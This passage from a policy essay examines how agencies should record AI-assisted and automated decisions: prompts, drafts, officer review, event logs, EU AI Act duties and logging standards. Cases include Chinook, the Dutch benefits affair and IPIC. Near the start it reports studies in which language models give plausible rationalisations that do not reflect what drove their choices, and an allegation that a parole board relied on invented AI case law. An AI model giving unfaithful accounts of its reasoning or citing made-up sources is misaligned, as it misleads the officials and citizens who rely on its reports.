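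Experiments give good grounds to doubt that a model's stated reasons explain its choices. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) put choices about affordable housing to three models. When the models had to give a rationale before answering, between one-fifth and more than one-third of their choices changed. An agency that adds "give your reasons" to a prompt may therefore change who gets a benefit, so it should test the new wording as it would a new rule. In an exploratory probe, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined 3,578 justifications that models gave for changing their answers. Some appealed to other people or a consensus that the prompt had never mentioned. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) found that models trained on shopping data tended to write a plausible account of a choice rather than the pattern they had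 learned. None of these experiments involved benefits casework, but if the same problem occurred in a letter, a caseworker would have no obvious way to notice it.

People's stated reasons can also differ from what drove their decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. *Judge AI* (2026) compares a GPT model's answers with an earlier experiment in which 31 judges decided a mock appeal. Sympathy seemed to influence the judges, but they avoided mentioning it. A few voted to reverse a conviction although their written reasoning suggested they meant to uphold it. The judges had only an hour, which may explain some of the slips.

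The law mostly uses reasons to commit an agency to grounds that others can test and that the agency can be expected to apply to the next case. A model's draft can serve this purpose if an official with authority checks it against the evidence and adopts it before the decision is issued. The draft may be an unreliable guide to what moved the decider, but it seems unfair to reject it for that if human reasons have the same fault. A reason that a model writes after the decision, however fluent, cannot serve this purpose, because nobody acted on it. It may show that the agency could have justified the decision, and the agency can use it to decide again, but it is not evidence of why the agency decided as it did. To find a hidden influence such as sympathy or bias, an auditor has to compare outcomes across many cases, whoever wrote the reasons.

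To tell these situations apart later, a reviewer needs four records. The prompt, including any standing instructions, shows whether the official supplied the grounds for the decision or left them to the model. The sources show what material the model had, so the reviewer can check whether the draft left out a threat described in an asylum claim or cited a document that does not exist. The draft, recorded with the model's version, shows what the model wrote, and the edits show what the official changed. An unedited draft does not prove that nobody read it, a problem the next section addresses.

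*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) uses an invented repair record to show how a reviewer's edits could be kept. Software scores two possible causes of a breakdown, a faulty sensor at 0.91 and a broken linkage at 0.84. The reviewer rejects one of the software's arguments, adds a note that a new sensor did not fix the fault, and approves the broken linkage as the cause. The record keeps each step with its reason, and the scores before and after.

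A decision record should identify its sources because models can cite ones that do not exist. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of AI-drafted rulings for Poland's National Board of Appeal, tried to reduce this risk by letting the model argue only from provisions and facts already extracted from the case. In a party press release, *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied* (O'Connor, 2026), an opposition politician in Tasmania alleged that the Parole Board used fake AI-generated case law when it set parole conditions. If the allegation is right, a saved prompt and draft would help show whether the model invented the cases and whether anyone checked them.

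American record-keeping rules give weaker protection. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, a prompt is likely a federal record if an agency saves it in its own system and either circulates it or uses it for official purposes. But an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create another, as soon as the later record exists. Under that rule, an agency could arguably delete the prompt and draft behind a refusal letter once the letter was finished. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI.

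An agency that keeps its prompts may still withhold them. The US housing department withheld more than 100 documents about using AI to pick regulations to change or abolish, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The department claimed that prompts and "deliberative AI input" were privileged, like confidential discussions among officials. The privilege exists so that staff can speak frankly before a decision, and an official's exploratory questions to a chatbot may deserve some of that protection. The privilege is harder to justify for instructions that produced the reasons in a refusal letter.

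### Chinook and the officers' notes

Canada's immigration department had already shown, without a language model, what happens when an agency keeps only the finished text. In 2018 it introduced Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel, for applications to visit, study or work in the country. Chinook copies details from the case management system into a spreadsheet so that an officer can look at many applications together, and it offers standard refusal wording that the officer can select and edit. The department says Chinook contains no AI and does not make decisions.

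When refused applicants went to the Federal Court, the department explained that it did not keep officers' working notes from the spreadsheet. The officer put the decision and the final reasons into the case management system, and the spreadsheet was then deleted. There are reasonable arguments for deleting it, since the official reasons survive and thousands of spreadsheets full of personal details would be a security risk.

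Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman who had lived in Canada for years, asked to stay on humanitarian grounds and was refused without reasons. When her lawyer asked for reasons, the department sent a junior officer's notes, which dwelt on her mental illness, her reliance on welfare and the number of her children. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada treated the notes as the reasons for the decision and set it aside because they gave a reasonable impression of bias. Baker might have lost if the officer had written the notes in a temporary spreadsheet and copied a standard paragraph into the file.

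The Federal Court has not treated the software as a problem in itself. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a judge described Chinook's contribution as AI, contrary to the department's account, but held that an officer had made the decision and that the only issue was whether it was reasonable. This approach works well for an applicant whose file contains bad reasons, since the court can overturn the refusal whatever tool the officer used, but it does not help an applicant whose file contains a reasonable standard paragraph that had little to do with the officer's thinking. Saving the working notes and the unedited standard text would make that mismatch detectable. The department could limit the security risk by storing each applicant's notes in that person's case file and deleting only the spreadsheet.

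### Whether AI decisions need a new kind of record

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Nicholas Caputo argues that asking agencies to explain AI outputs invites rationalisation and shows only that the agency can give a plausible account. He proposes that each system instead have a "Model and System Dossier" in the administrative record. It would set out the system's role, where its data came from, its test results for different groups, changes made to it, the people responsible for it and any limits its supplier imposes on disclosure. The agency would have to notify the public of any update that significantly changes outcomes and explain the expected effect. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had followed set audit standards, though challengers could still prove specific flaws.

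This approach is attractive because one dossier serves thousands of decisions, and an audit tests what a system does. But the presumption could hurt individuals. The pension scheme's dossier could accurately report a 0.5% rate of false matches, and Mrs K would be one of the 1,980 people falsely matched. She would still need the two entries. Caputo would add the dossier to the existing record, not replace it, so a case could have both, but a court that has given credit for the audit may look less closely at hers.

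The National Archives takes nearly the opposite view. Its guidance applies the existing definition of a federal record to AI material, so the same rules cover a report or an email whether or not a model drafted it. This is simple for staff to follow, but it fails when a text's value depends on how it was produced, as when a model chose the reasons given for a decision.

Brandes would use the same decision record for people and software. The record would list a model's output as evidence and state separately who adopted it and under which rule. For individual cases this seems the better approach, because it covers Mrs K's simple program as well as a language model. A scheme that used a model to draft letters would only need to attach the prompt, sources, draft and edits to the record.

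James Broughel, an economist, doubts that better records will lead to better decisions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he warns that agencies whose incentives stay the same may use AI to produce better-looking justifications, and he wants reforms that hold them accountable for outcomes. Caputo accepts that incentives matter. The warning applies to sufficient records too, since an agency could have a model write ten specific and convincing answers about a decision nobody had thought through. A tribunal can test those answers only against records that the model did not write.

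People also need to know that a prompt exists before they can request it. Bridget Dooling, an American law professor, makes a similar point about regulations in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). She argues that people who might sue do not know which rules to challenge, because agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules and AI-written text can pass unnoticed. For individual decisions, one line in the letter stating that a model drafted it would tell the recipient what to request.

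## How a record shows that a person decided

A refusal letter that matches a model's draft word for word could come from an official who checked every line and found nothing to change, or from one who never read it. When questioned, agencies usually say that an official made the decision. In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers decide asylum claims and that the AI tools "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). HMRC said much the same about its Child Benefit suspensions, as did India's Election Commission about notices that officers signed by the thousand.

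Whether a person made the decision matters legally, because an agency can escape the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions by adding a person to the process. In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) describe six ways for software and officials to share a decision, from software that offers options to software that acts unaided. They warn that minimal human involvement can take a decision outside the legal definition of automation, even if the person had no real chance of changing the outcome. To close this gap, European data protection guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies a test of whether the human involvement was "meaningful".

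According to an article in Counsel, a magazine for English barristers, the Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that a human is responsible for the computers. An agency that oversees them too little may be unlawfully delegating its power, or "fettering its discretion", which means binding itself in advance instead of considering each case.

### Four conditions and their traces

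A person has made a decision that protects people if she could have reached a different outcome and had the means to tell whether she should. This requires authority, access to the evidence, time and freedom to disagree. An officer who approves each match before the pension scheme stops a pension would need all four.

| Condition | What the officer needs | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to keep a pension in payment without a manager's consent | A written delegation, and past rejections that managers let stand |
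| Access to evidence | Both entries, the pensioner's address and her payment history | A list of what the screen showed and what the officer opened |
| Time | Enough minutes to compare them | The number of cases per officer, and the times of opening and deciding |
| Freedom to disagree | A rejection that costs her no more than an approval | The design of the form, any targets, and how managers treated officers who often rejected |

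At best, the officer's signature shows only who she was. Much of the evidence is outside Mrs K's file, in staffing figures and manuals. At ten minutes a case, the 5,580 people whom the software flagged in its first month would take 930 hours to review, or about a month's work for six officers. If the scheme assigned one officer to the task, an auditor could tell without looking at any single case that she could not have reviewed them all properly.

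### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office pays childcare benefit as an advance during the year and settles the amount afterwards. Parents pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years the office reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. A small gap in a family's papers could therefore lead to a very large debt. The journalist Heikkilä interviewed one mother, Chermaine Leysner, whose dispute with the office lasted nine years.

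The Dutch tax office used a risk classification model to choose some of the families it checked. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines this as a system for scoring applications by their risk of inaccuracy. The model used machine learning and adapted as it processed more cases. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that one of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores.

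An official had to review each flagged person by hand, but the office gave that official no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The review therefore could not be much of a check. Parents who asked what mistake they had made got no answer, partly because the staff did not know either, as EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* explains. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, adds that the official's involvement made the process only semi-automated, so parents had no GDPR right to learn the system's logic.

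An officer who reads the file without the software's score can form an independent view, while one who learns why the software flagged the case may look for confirmation. But the Dutch officials knew that the person was under suspicion and had no stated ground they could test, which is the worst combination. An agency that wants blind review also has to hide the flag itself, for example by mixing flagged claims with randomly drawn ones and not telling the officer which is which. The agency would then also learn how often unflagged claims contain errors.

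The records that parents and judges saw were incomplete. In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency in Eindhoven that they all used. It asked parents for evidence without telling them clearly what was missing, and it did not give the courts every relevant document it held. When some parents obtained their files in late 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages. A judge who read those files could not have told whether anyone had considered a family's own circumstances before stopping its benefits.

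*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee report published in December 2020, found that the authorities had violated "fundamental principles of the rule of law", as quoted by EDRi. The government resigned the following month. The committee also found that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the office had kept data it no longer needed on the second nationality of some 1.4 million people. The regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

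The model was not to blame for all of this. Amnesty International's question-and-answer sheet *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls it a small but important part of the affair. Leysner received her first demand in 2012, a year before the office introduced the model. A full log of the scores would have exposed the use of nationality, but the rule that turned a missing receipt into a debt for the whole year was a written policy that officials applied by hand.

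By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and those who lost more can claim further compensation. Parents have waited years for their files and a final assessment, because staff have to work out what happened to each family from the same poor records. In 2025 the government expected the work to run beyond 2026.

### A British tool that asks for reasons only on rejection

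The Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. It applies hand-written "business rules" to case records and returns the results in order of priority. ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) settled a freedom-of-information dispute in which the Home Office described how IPIC works. (The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain.) The department said that IPIC is not trained on data and only makes recommendations. It said that a member of staff accepts or rejects each one, that managers set no targets for either, and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

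These safeguards are useful, and the separate entry gives an official a second chance to stop. The Commissioner accepted the description, partly because the redacted user guides supported it. But the dispute was about whether the department could withhold parts of its documents, and a user guide is only evidence of what staff should do. The department also checks a random sample of its data and rules each year. These checks may find a bad rule, but they would not reveal an official who accepts everything.

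The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the guidance after a year of requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group says training materials mention recommendations about deportation and bail conditions. The Home Office denies that IPIC recommends whether to grant bail or what the conditions should be, and the Commissioner did not read the guide as showing a wider use.

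Requiring officials to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation can distort decisions without anybody intending it. Suppose an official receives 100 recommendations in a day and doubts 15 of them. If each explanation takes five minutes, rejecting all 15 adds an hour and a quarter to her day. She might reject only the eight clearest cases and accept the other seven.

The same rule distorts the record. An auditor would count 92 acceptances and might conclude that the official agreed with the software 92% of the time, when she agreed in only 85 cases and the record doesn't show which seven she doubted. The auditor would have written reasons for the eight decisions to leave someone alone but none for the 92 that could lead to enforcement, which are the ones people may need to challenge. If the department then used acceptances as proof that its rules worked, it would count the seven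 doubted cases in the rules' favour.

In the department's defence, reasons for rejections show the people who maintain the rules where those rules fail, and if every acceptance needed a reason, staff would soon paste in a standard sentence. Some officials might also reject cases out of laziness or favouritism. A fairer design could ask for a short reason on every rejection and on a random tenth of acceptances, without telling officials in advance which ones, and allow the same time to reverse either.

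In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool that reviews electronic monitoring. Privacy International (2025) argues that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review and don't learn enough about the tools to challenge them. IPIC was still among the Home Office systems listed in *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) in October 2026. The department defends its secrecy by arguing that migrants could use its criteria to avoid enforcement. That argument doesn't seem to apply to acceptance rates, which don't reveal the criteria and would be the obvious first test of the department's claim that staff decide.

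### Experiments on following advice

Critics of these arrangements often cite automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. The evidence for it among officials is mixed.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to choose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Some participants saw a prediction from an algorithm, and others saw the same prediction from a human expert. Across three experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to act on a low score if the teacher's name suggested an ethnic minority background. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not show this pattern, perhaps because it took place after the benefits affair had become a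 national scandal. The experiments compared two kinds of advice, so they don't show whether people rely too much on both.

Real casework gives some grounds for optimism. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose screening tool had temporarily shown some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to compare with the score.

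More recent studies are less encouraging. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions. Participants were as likely to follow recommendations from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, describes a trial covering 1,891 first court hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and the score alone generally did worse than the judge.

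Two experiments are relevant to designing a form. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged, which made flagging one more work, engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. The participants were not immigration officials, but IPIC's rule creates the same incentive. *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, used a simulated court task and found that wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement. An agency can therefore have the official enter a provisional view before seeing the recommendation. If the software stores both this view and the final decision, an auditor can see how often the recommendation changed the official's mind.

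### What the traces can and cannot show

Agencies can easily record how long an official spent on a case, which screens she opened, how often she overrode the software and what reasons she gave. These records are generally better evidence that she did not review the case than that she did.

The time an official spent on a case can show that she did not read the whole record. An asylum interview transcript of 50 pages, at 250 words a page, takes about 50 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. An official who decided the claim in 15 minutes did not read all of it, though she may have read the pages that mattered. A logged hour shows little, because she may have spent it on something else. A fall in the average time is also hard to interpret. The Home Office's pilot of its other asylum tool, which searches country policy information, saved 37 minutes a case, according to EIN, an immigration law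 information service. The tool is meant to save time, and the average would fall whether officials found the right policy sooner or stopped checking it.

The record of opened screens is one-sided in the same way. An official who relied on a summary and never opened the transcript cannot have noticed an omission, but one who opened it may have looked at only one page. The record would still be useful for the asylum summaries, since 23% of caseworkers in the pilot were not fully confident in them, according to Open Rights Group. An auditor could check whether those caseworkers opened the transcript more often than the others.

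An override rate can be interpreted only if the software's error rate is known. The software flagged 5,580 people in the pension scheme as dead, but 1,980 of them are alive, so a perfect officer would reject 35% of the matches. If the officers rejected 5%, or 279, the scheme would stop the pensions of at least 1,701 living people, and an auditor could conclude that the review was failing. But a rate of 35% would not prove that the review was working. Officers who rejected 1,980 matches at random would correctly continue the pensions of about 700 living people, but they would stop the pensions of nearly 1,300 others and keep paying nearly 1,300 dead people.

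Reasons for overriding are more informative if they mention a fact that the software did not use. "Signed for her payment on 12 February, after the recorded death" shows that an officer looked at Mrs K's payment history, whereas an officer could write "Insufficient match" without looking at it. Even a good reason applies only to its own case. Officers write most of their reasons when they reject the software's result, so an auditor learns least about the approvals.

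A direct check is often cheaper than any of these. The scheme could telephone 100 randomly chosen people whose matches the officers approved. If the officers had rejected only 279 matches, all of them correctly, about 32 of the 100 would turn out to be alive. When a telephone call can't settle the truth, as in an asylum claim, a second official could decide a random sample of cases again from the full evidence, without seeing the software's output or the first decision. Two officials may reasonably differ, so the agency also needs to know how often officials disagree on cases decided without software.

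### Surveillance and ritual

Staff have good reason to dislike records that time every case and list every document, because managers can use them to see who is slow, and a manager with a backlog will be tempted to. Officials who know they are being monitored can open each document for a few seconds and wait before pressing "approve". The log would then no longer be a reliable sign that they had considered the evidence. A compulsory tick beside "I have considered all the evidence" is worse, because it takes no effort and the agency can still present it to a tribunal as evidence.

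An agency can limit the damage by reporting decision times and override rates only for whole offices, and by not using them to set pay or appraise staff. Office-wide figures would make it harder to spot one careless official among 50 careful ones. A reasonable compromise would let managers look at an individual's records only after repeat decisions or successful appeals point to a problem, and let a tribunal see the records for the case before it. Logs can also be false, and staff may alter them. A later section discusses both problems.

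Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes a faulty tool look acceptable while shifting blame onto front-line staff. He wants agencies to justify using a tool at all, and to show beforehand that people can oversee it effectively. The experiments give this argument considerable support. It is weaker as an objection to keeping traces, because without them an agency could keep claiming that its officials decide and nobody could disprove it.

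Green's point is strongest where the file is thin. If the pension officer sees only a name and a year of birth in each register, and these details match, she has no evidence beyond what the program used and so no further reason to doubt the match. Even with full authority, an hour per case and no fear of her manager, she would still approve ending Mrs K's pension. The log would correctly show that she had made a genuine decision. She needs new evidence, and the quickest way to get it is to write to Mrs K before the payments stop.

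## What the software should log

An officer's reading times and overrides take up only a few lines of an event log. Most of the log records what data the software read, which rule or model it used, what it produced and what happened next. Nobody was watching when the pension scheme's program matched Mrs K to a dead woman, so if the program had logged nothing, no witness could have supplied the details later.

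### A log entry, field by field

A useful entry for that match would have eight fields.

| Field | Invented entry for Mrs K | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 02:14:07, with the time zone | Tell whether the match came before or after a change to the register |
| Case | Pension number 118204 | Find the entry from her case file, and the file from the entry |
| Input version | Copies of her payment-list entry and death entry 5531 as they stood that night | See exactly what the program compared |
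| Data source | The scheme's payment list, and the file that the national register of deaths sent on 1 March | Ask the right office about a doubtful entry |
| Rule or model version | Program version 4.2, with its settings | Run the same program again |
| Output | Match | Compare it with the result of a second run |
| User | None (scheduled run) | Reject a later claim that an officer approved the match |
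| Next action | Stop instruction 90417, effective in April | Follow the match to the missed payment |

The software should log copies of the two entries as well as the number 5531, because the number points to a place in another office's database, and that office may change what is there. The entries are short, so the copies take up perhaps a kilobyte per person, or less than six megabytes for the 5,580 people flagged in the first month.

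The program should also write one entry for the whole run, recording how many pensioners and deaths it read and how many matches it found. If a fault cut off the payment list after 380,000 names, every individual entry would still look normal. Only the total would show that the program had not checked the other 20,000 people.

### Replaying a decision

An auditor replays a decision by running the old program on the old data and comparing the result with the logged output. For Mrs K's decision, the auditor looks up her entry by pension number, takes the two copies, installs version 4.2 with the same settings on a separate computer, and runs it. If the result is "match", the program did what the log shows. If not, the log omits something that affected the result, or somebody has changed the program or the log.

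The auditor can also change one thing at a time, for example to confirm that a different birth year would have saved Mrs K's pension. The auditor could then replay all 5,580 stored pairs under a stricter rule that also compares the person's district. This would show how many pensions the stricter rule would have left in place, but not how many of those pensioners are alive, since some people die away from home.

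Replay tests only the software. If the scheme has kept everything, all 5,580 replays will succeed, including those for the 1,980 living people whom the program wrongly matched.

### What makes a replay fail

Software updates are the most obvious obstacle to replaying a decision. An agency that replaces version 4.2 with 4.3 must keep the old code, and for a machine-learning model it must also keep the model file and the code that prepares its inputs. If the model keeps learning from new cases, as the Dutch tax office's did, the agency must save a copy after every change. Engineers can make this manageable by giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends. If the agency uses a language model that a company hosts on its own servers, it should log the exact version, because a general product name may refer to a newer model next month.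 Even with the exact version logged, the agency can't replay the decision once the company has withdrawn that model.

Overwriting a database causes the same problem for the data. Copying the inputs prevents this, as does keeping two dates for every fact, one for when it was true and one for when the database held it. Suppose the woman in entry 5531 died on 9 January, the registrar entered the death on 20 February, and a clerk added her full date of birth on 15 May. An auditor who queries such a database for its contents on 3 March gets the entry without the full date of birth, as the matching program did. A database with only the date of death would return today's version, which includes the full date of birth.

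The agency has to store the output that the official actually read, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on a later run. A model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability, and the software around it usually picks among them at random. An agency can turn this randomness off, but a hosted model's answers may still vary, because servers process many requests together and small rounding differences can tip a close choice. Suppose a model leaves a threat out of its summary of an asylum interview in 15% of runs, and the official read one of those summaries. A reviewer who reruns the prompt once has an 85% chance of getting a summary that includes the threat, which would wrongly suggest that the official had seen it. Even twenty reruns would all include it about 4% of the time. Reruns can still show how often the tool would make the same omission for other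 claimants.

Finally, a contractor may run the software and send the agency only the results. The agency then depends on the contractor to keep the logs, hand them over in a readable form and stay in business. If the contractor's product calls another company's model, each company may hold part of the record of one decision. The simplest protection is a contract that gives the agency the full log entries every day to store itself.

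### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the copy published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. *Recital 58*, part of the preamble in the same copy, counts social security and support in old age among these benefits.

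The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. An agency that builds its own scoring model is both. The deployer's duties in the table come from the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Duty | Who owes it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider | 12 |
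| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | 19 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer | 26(6) |
| Make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative | Deployer | 26(4) |
| Not use a system that is missing from the EU's database | Public authority as deployer | 26(8) |
| Tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them | Deployer | 26(11) |

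Article 12 lists three purposes for logs: finding risks and major modifications, the provider's monitoring of its product after sale, and the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. It does not list helping a person to appeal, and none of the three articles gives that person a right to see the log. This is partly because the Act regulates products and leaves most of the relationship between citizens and officials to national law. Still, *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* suggests that administrative lawyers may be disappointed to find no chapter on how public authorities use AI or on the rights of the people affected.

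For most systems, the Act leaves the content of the log open. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The same list would work well for a pension scheme that checks names against a register of deaths. It seems odd that the law doesn't require these records when a program stops someone's pension because of a name match.

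Logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For a benefit decision, that should mean at least until the time for appeals has run out. But the Act does not specify this, and an agency that kept logs for only six months could delete a March entry in September. By comparison, Robodebt letters asked people about earnings from up to five years before.

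The words "under its control" leave a larger gap. An agency that uses a contractor's hosted system may control no logs and so have no obligation under Article 26(6). The contractor may delete its own copy after the minimum period. The 2026 amendments require a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This helps a contractor get records from the company that supplies its language model, but it does not give the agency a right to them.

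### When the duties apply, and to which software

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and the other high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. It attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

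Systems already in use by December 2027 have longer to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended rule, under which the Act applies to an existing system only after a significant change in its design. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires it to keep a log. It may be reasonable for a company that needs a certificate to wait for a standard, but the lack of a standard is a weak reason for a pension office to put off saving two database entries.

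The logging duties, like Article 86, would probably not cover Mrs K's match, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out simple rules written by people. The Commission's examples of software outside the definition include a program that sorts or filters a database by set criteria, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). A matching program that had learned from past cases how much weight to give each spelling difference would probably count as AI, and probably as high-risk AI, because it would be used to stop pensions. Robodebt's averaging and West Bengal's discrepancy rules would fall outside the definition if Australia and India had the same law. Rule-based systems like these are the easiest to log and replay, because they have no model to preserve and no randomness.

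### The two logging standards

Technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a product that meets it also meets the matching requirements of the Act. Two logging standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers logging for AI systems in general, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links logging to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour between the international and European bodies.

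The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, previewed by the standards bookseller iTeh Standards in *Artificial intelligence*, suggests five parts for a log entry: a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data themselves, and a severity rating. Three kinds of events can trigger an entry: those from normal operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs, and user requests and their outcomes; those from automated monitoring, which might detect an attack, a bias or a gradual change in the model's performance; and those from people, as when an official intervenes. An annex gives an optional example of an information model, which defines the fields in an entry and how entries relate.

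The provider chooses which events to log according to risk. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and logging has costs and can slow the system down. Providers must document their choices, including what the system does if its log storage fills up. The pension scheme would do well to program the software not to stop any pension until it has written the log entry.

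The European draft defines an event as a change of state, including an expected change that does not happen. This is useful for a benefits office, where the most important facts are often that a letter was never sent or a reply never came. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* also has the provider set the level of traceability based on possible harms. If a harm is irreversible, the logs must last until somebody can identify it and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months.

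The same draft says that traceability under Article 12 requires logs that let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it worked like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log can meet this requirement and still be useless to the person affected by the decision.

Neither standard has been published as a European standard yet. The international one reached its final draft by June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, now lists it as a 2026 standard in *Artificial intelligence*, while StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still labels it a final draft, so it is either newly published or close to it. iTeh Standards forecasts the European edition for June 2027. The other standard, a European draft, went out for public comment on 28 May 2026 and is forecast for publication in May 2027.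 Those dates would leave organisations about six months before the duties apply, if there are no further delays.

### Mrs K's match under the standards

If the scheme voluntarily followed the international draft, its software would find no error, attack or unusual input on 3 March, because Mrs K's entry is as ordinary as any other. It would log the match as the outcome of a routine request, probably with low severity, because the software worked. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the draft's required content, much of which concerns malfunctions: error codes, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. The wrong match would produce none of these, even though it stops Mrs K's income.

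The five suggested parts do not include a case number or a next action, although a scheme could put both in the data. Whether it does depends on how its managers judge the risk. Those who thought a name and a birth year proved identity would see little reason to log each comparison.

If they logged everything in the first table, the log entry would be complete and the replay would succeed. But the log entry would look the same whether Mrs K had died, another woman had died, or the registrar had typed the wrong birth year for a third. It would show that the program compared two entries correctly, but not which of these things happened in the port on 9 January.

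### Records management, provenance and government rules

ISO 15489, the international standard on records management, starts from the activity that a record documents rather than from the machine. Under the standard, an authoritative record should be authentic, reliable, complete and unaltered, and usable, which includes being linked to the business that produced it. A log entry that nobody can connect to Mrs K's case file is therefore a poor record even if every field is right. The standard is less useful for software because it does not specify that an agency must keep old program versions or fix a model's settings.

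The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a provenance model called PROV in 2013. PROV describes the history of data in terms of entities (such as a database entry), activities (such as a matching run) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible), and the relations between them. For example, an activity may have *used* one entity and *generated* another, and one agent may have *acted on behalf of* another.

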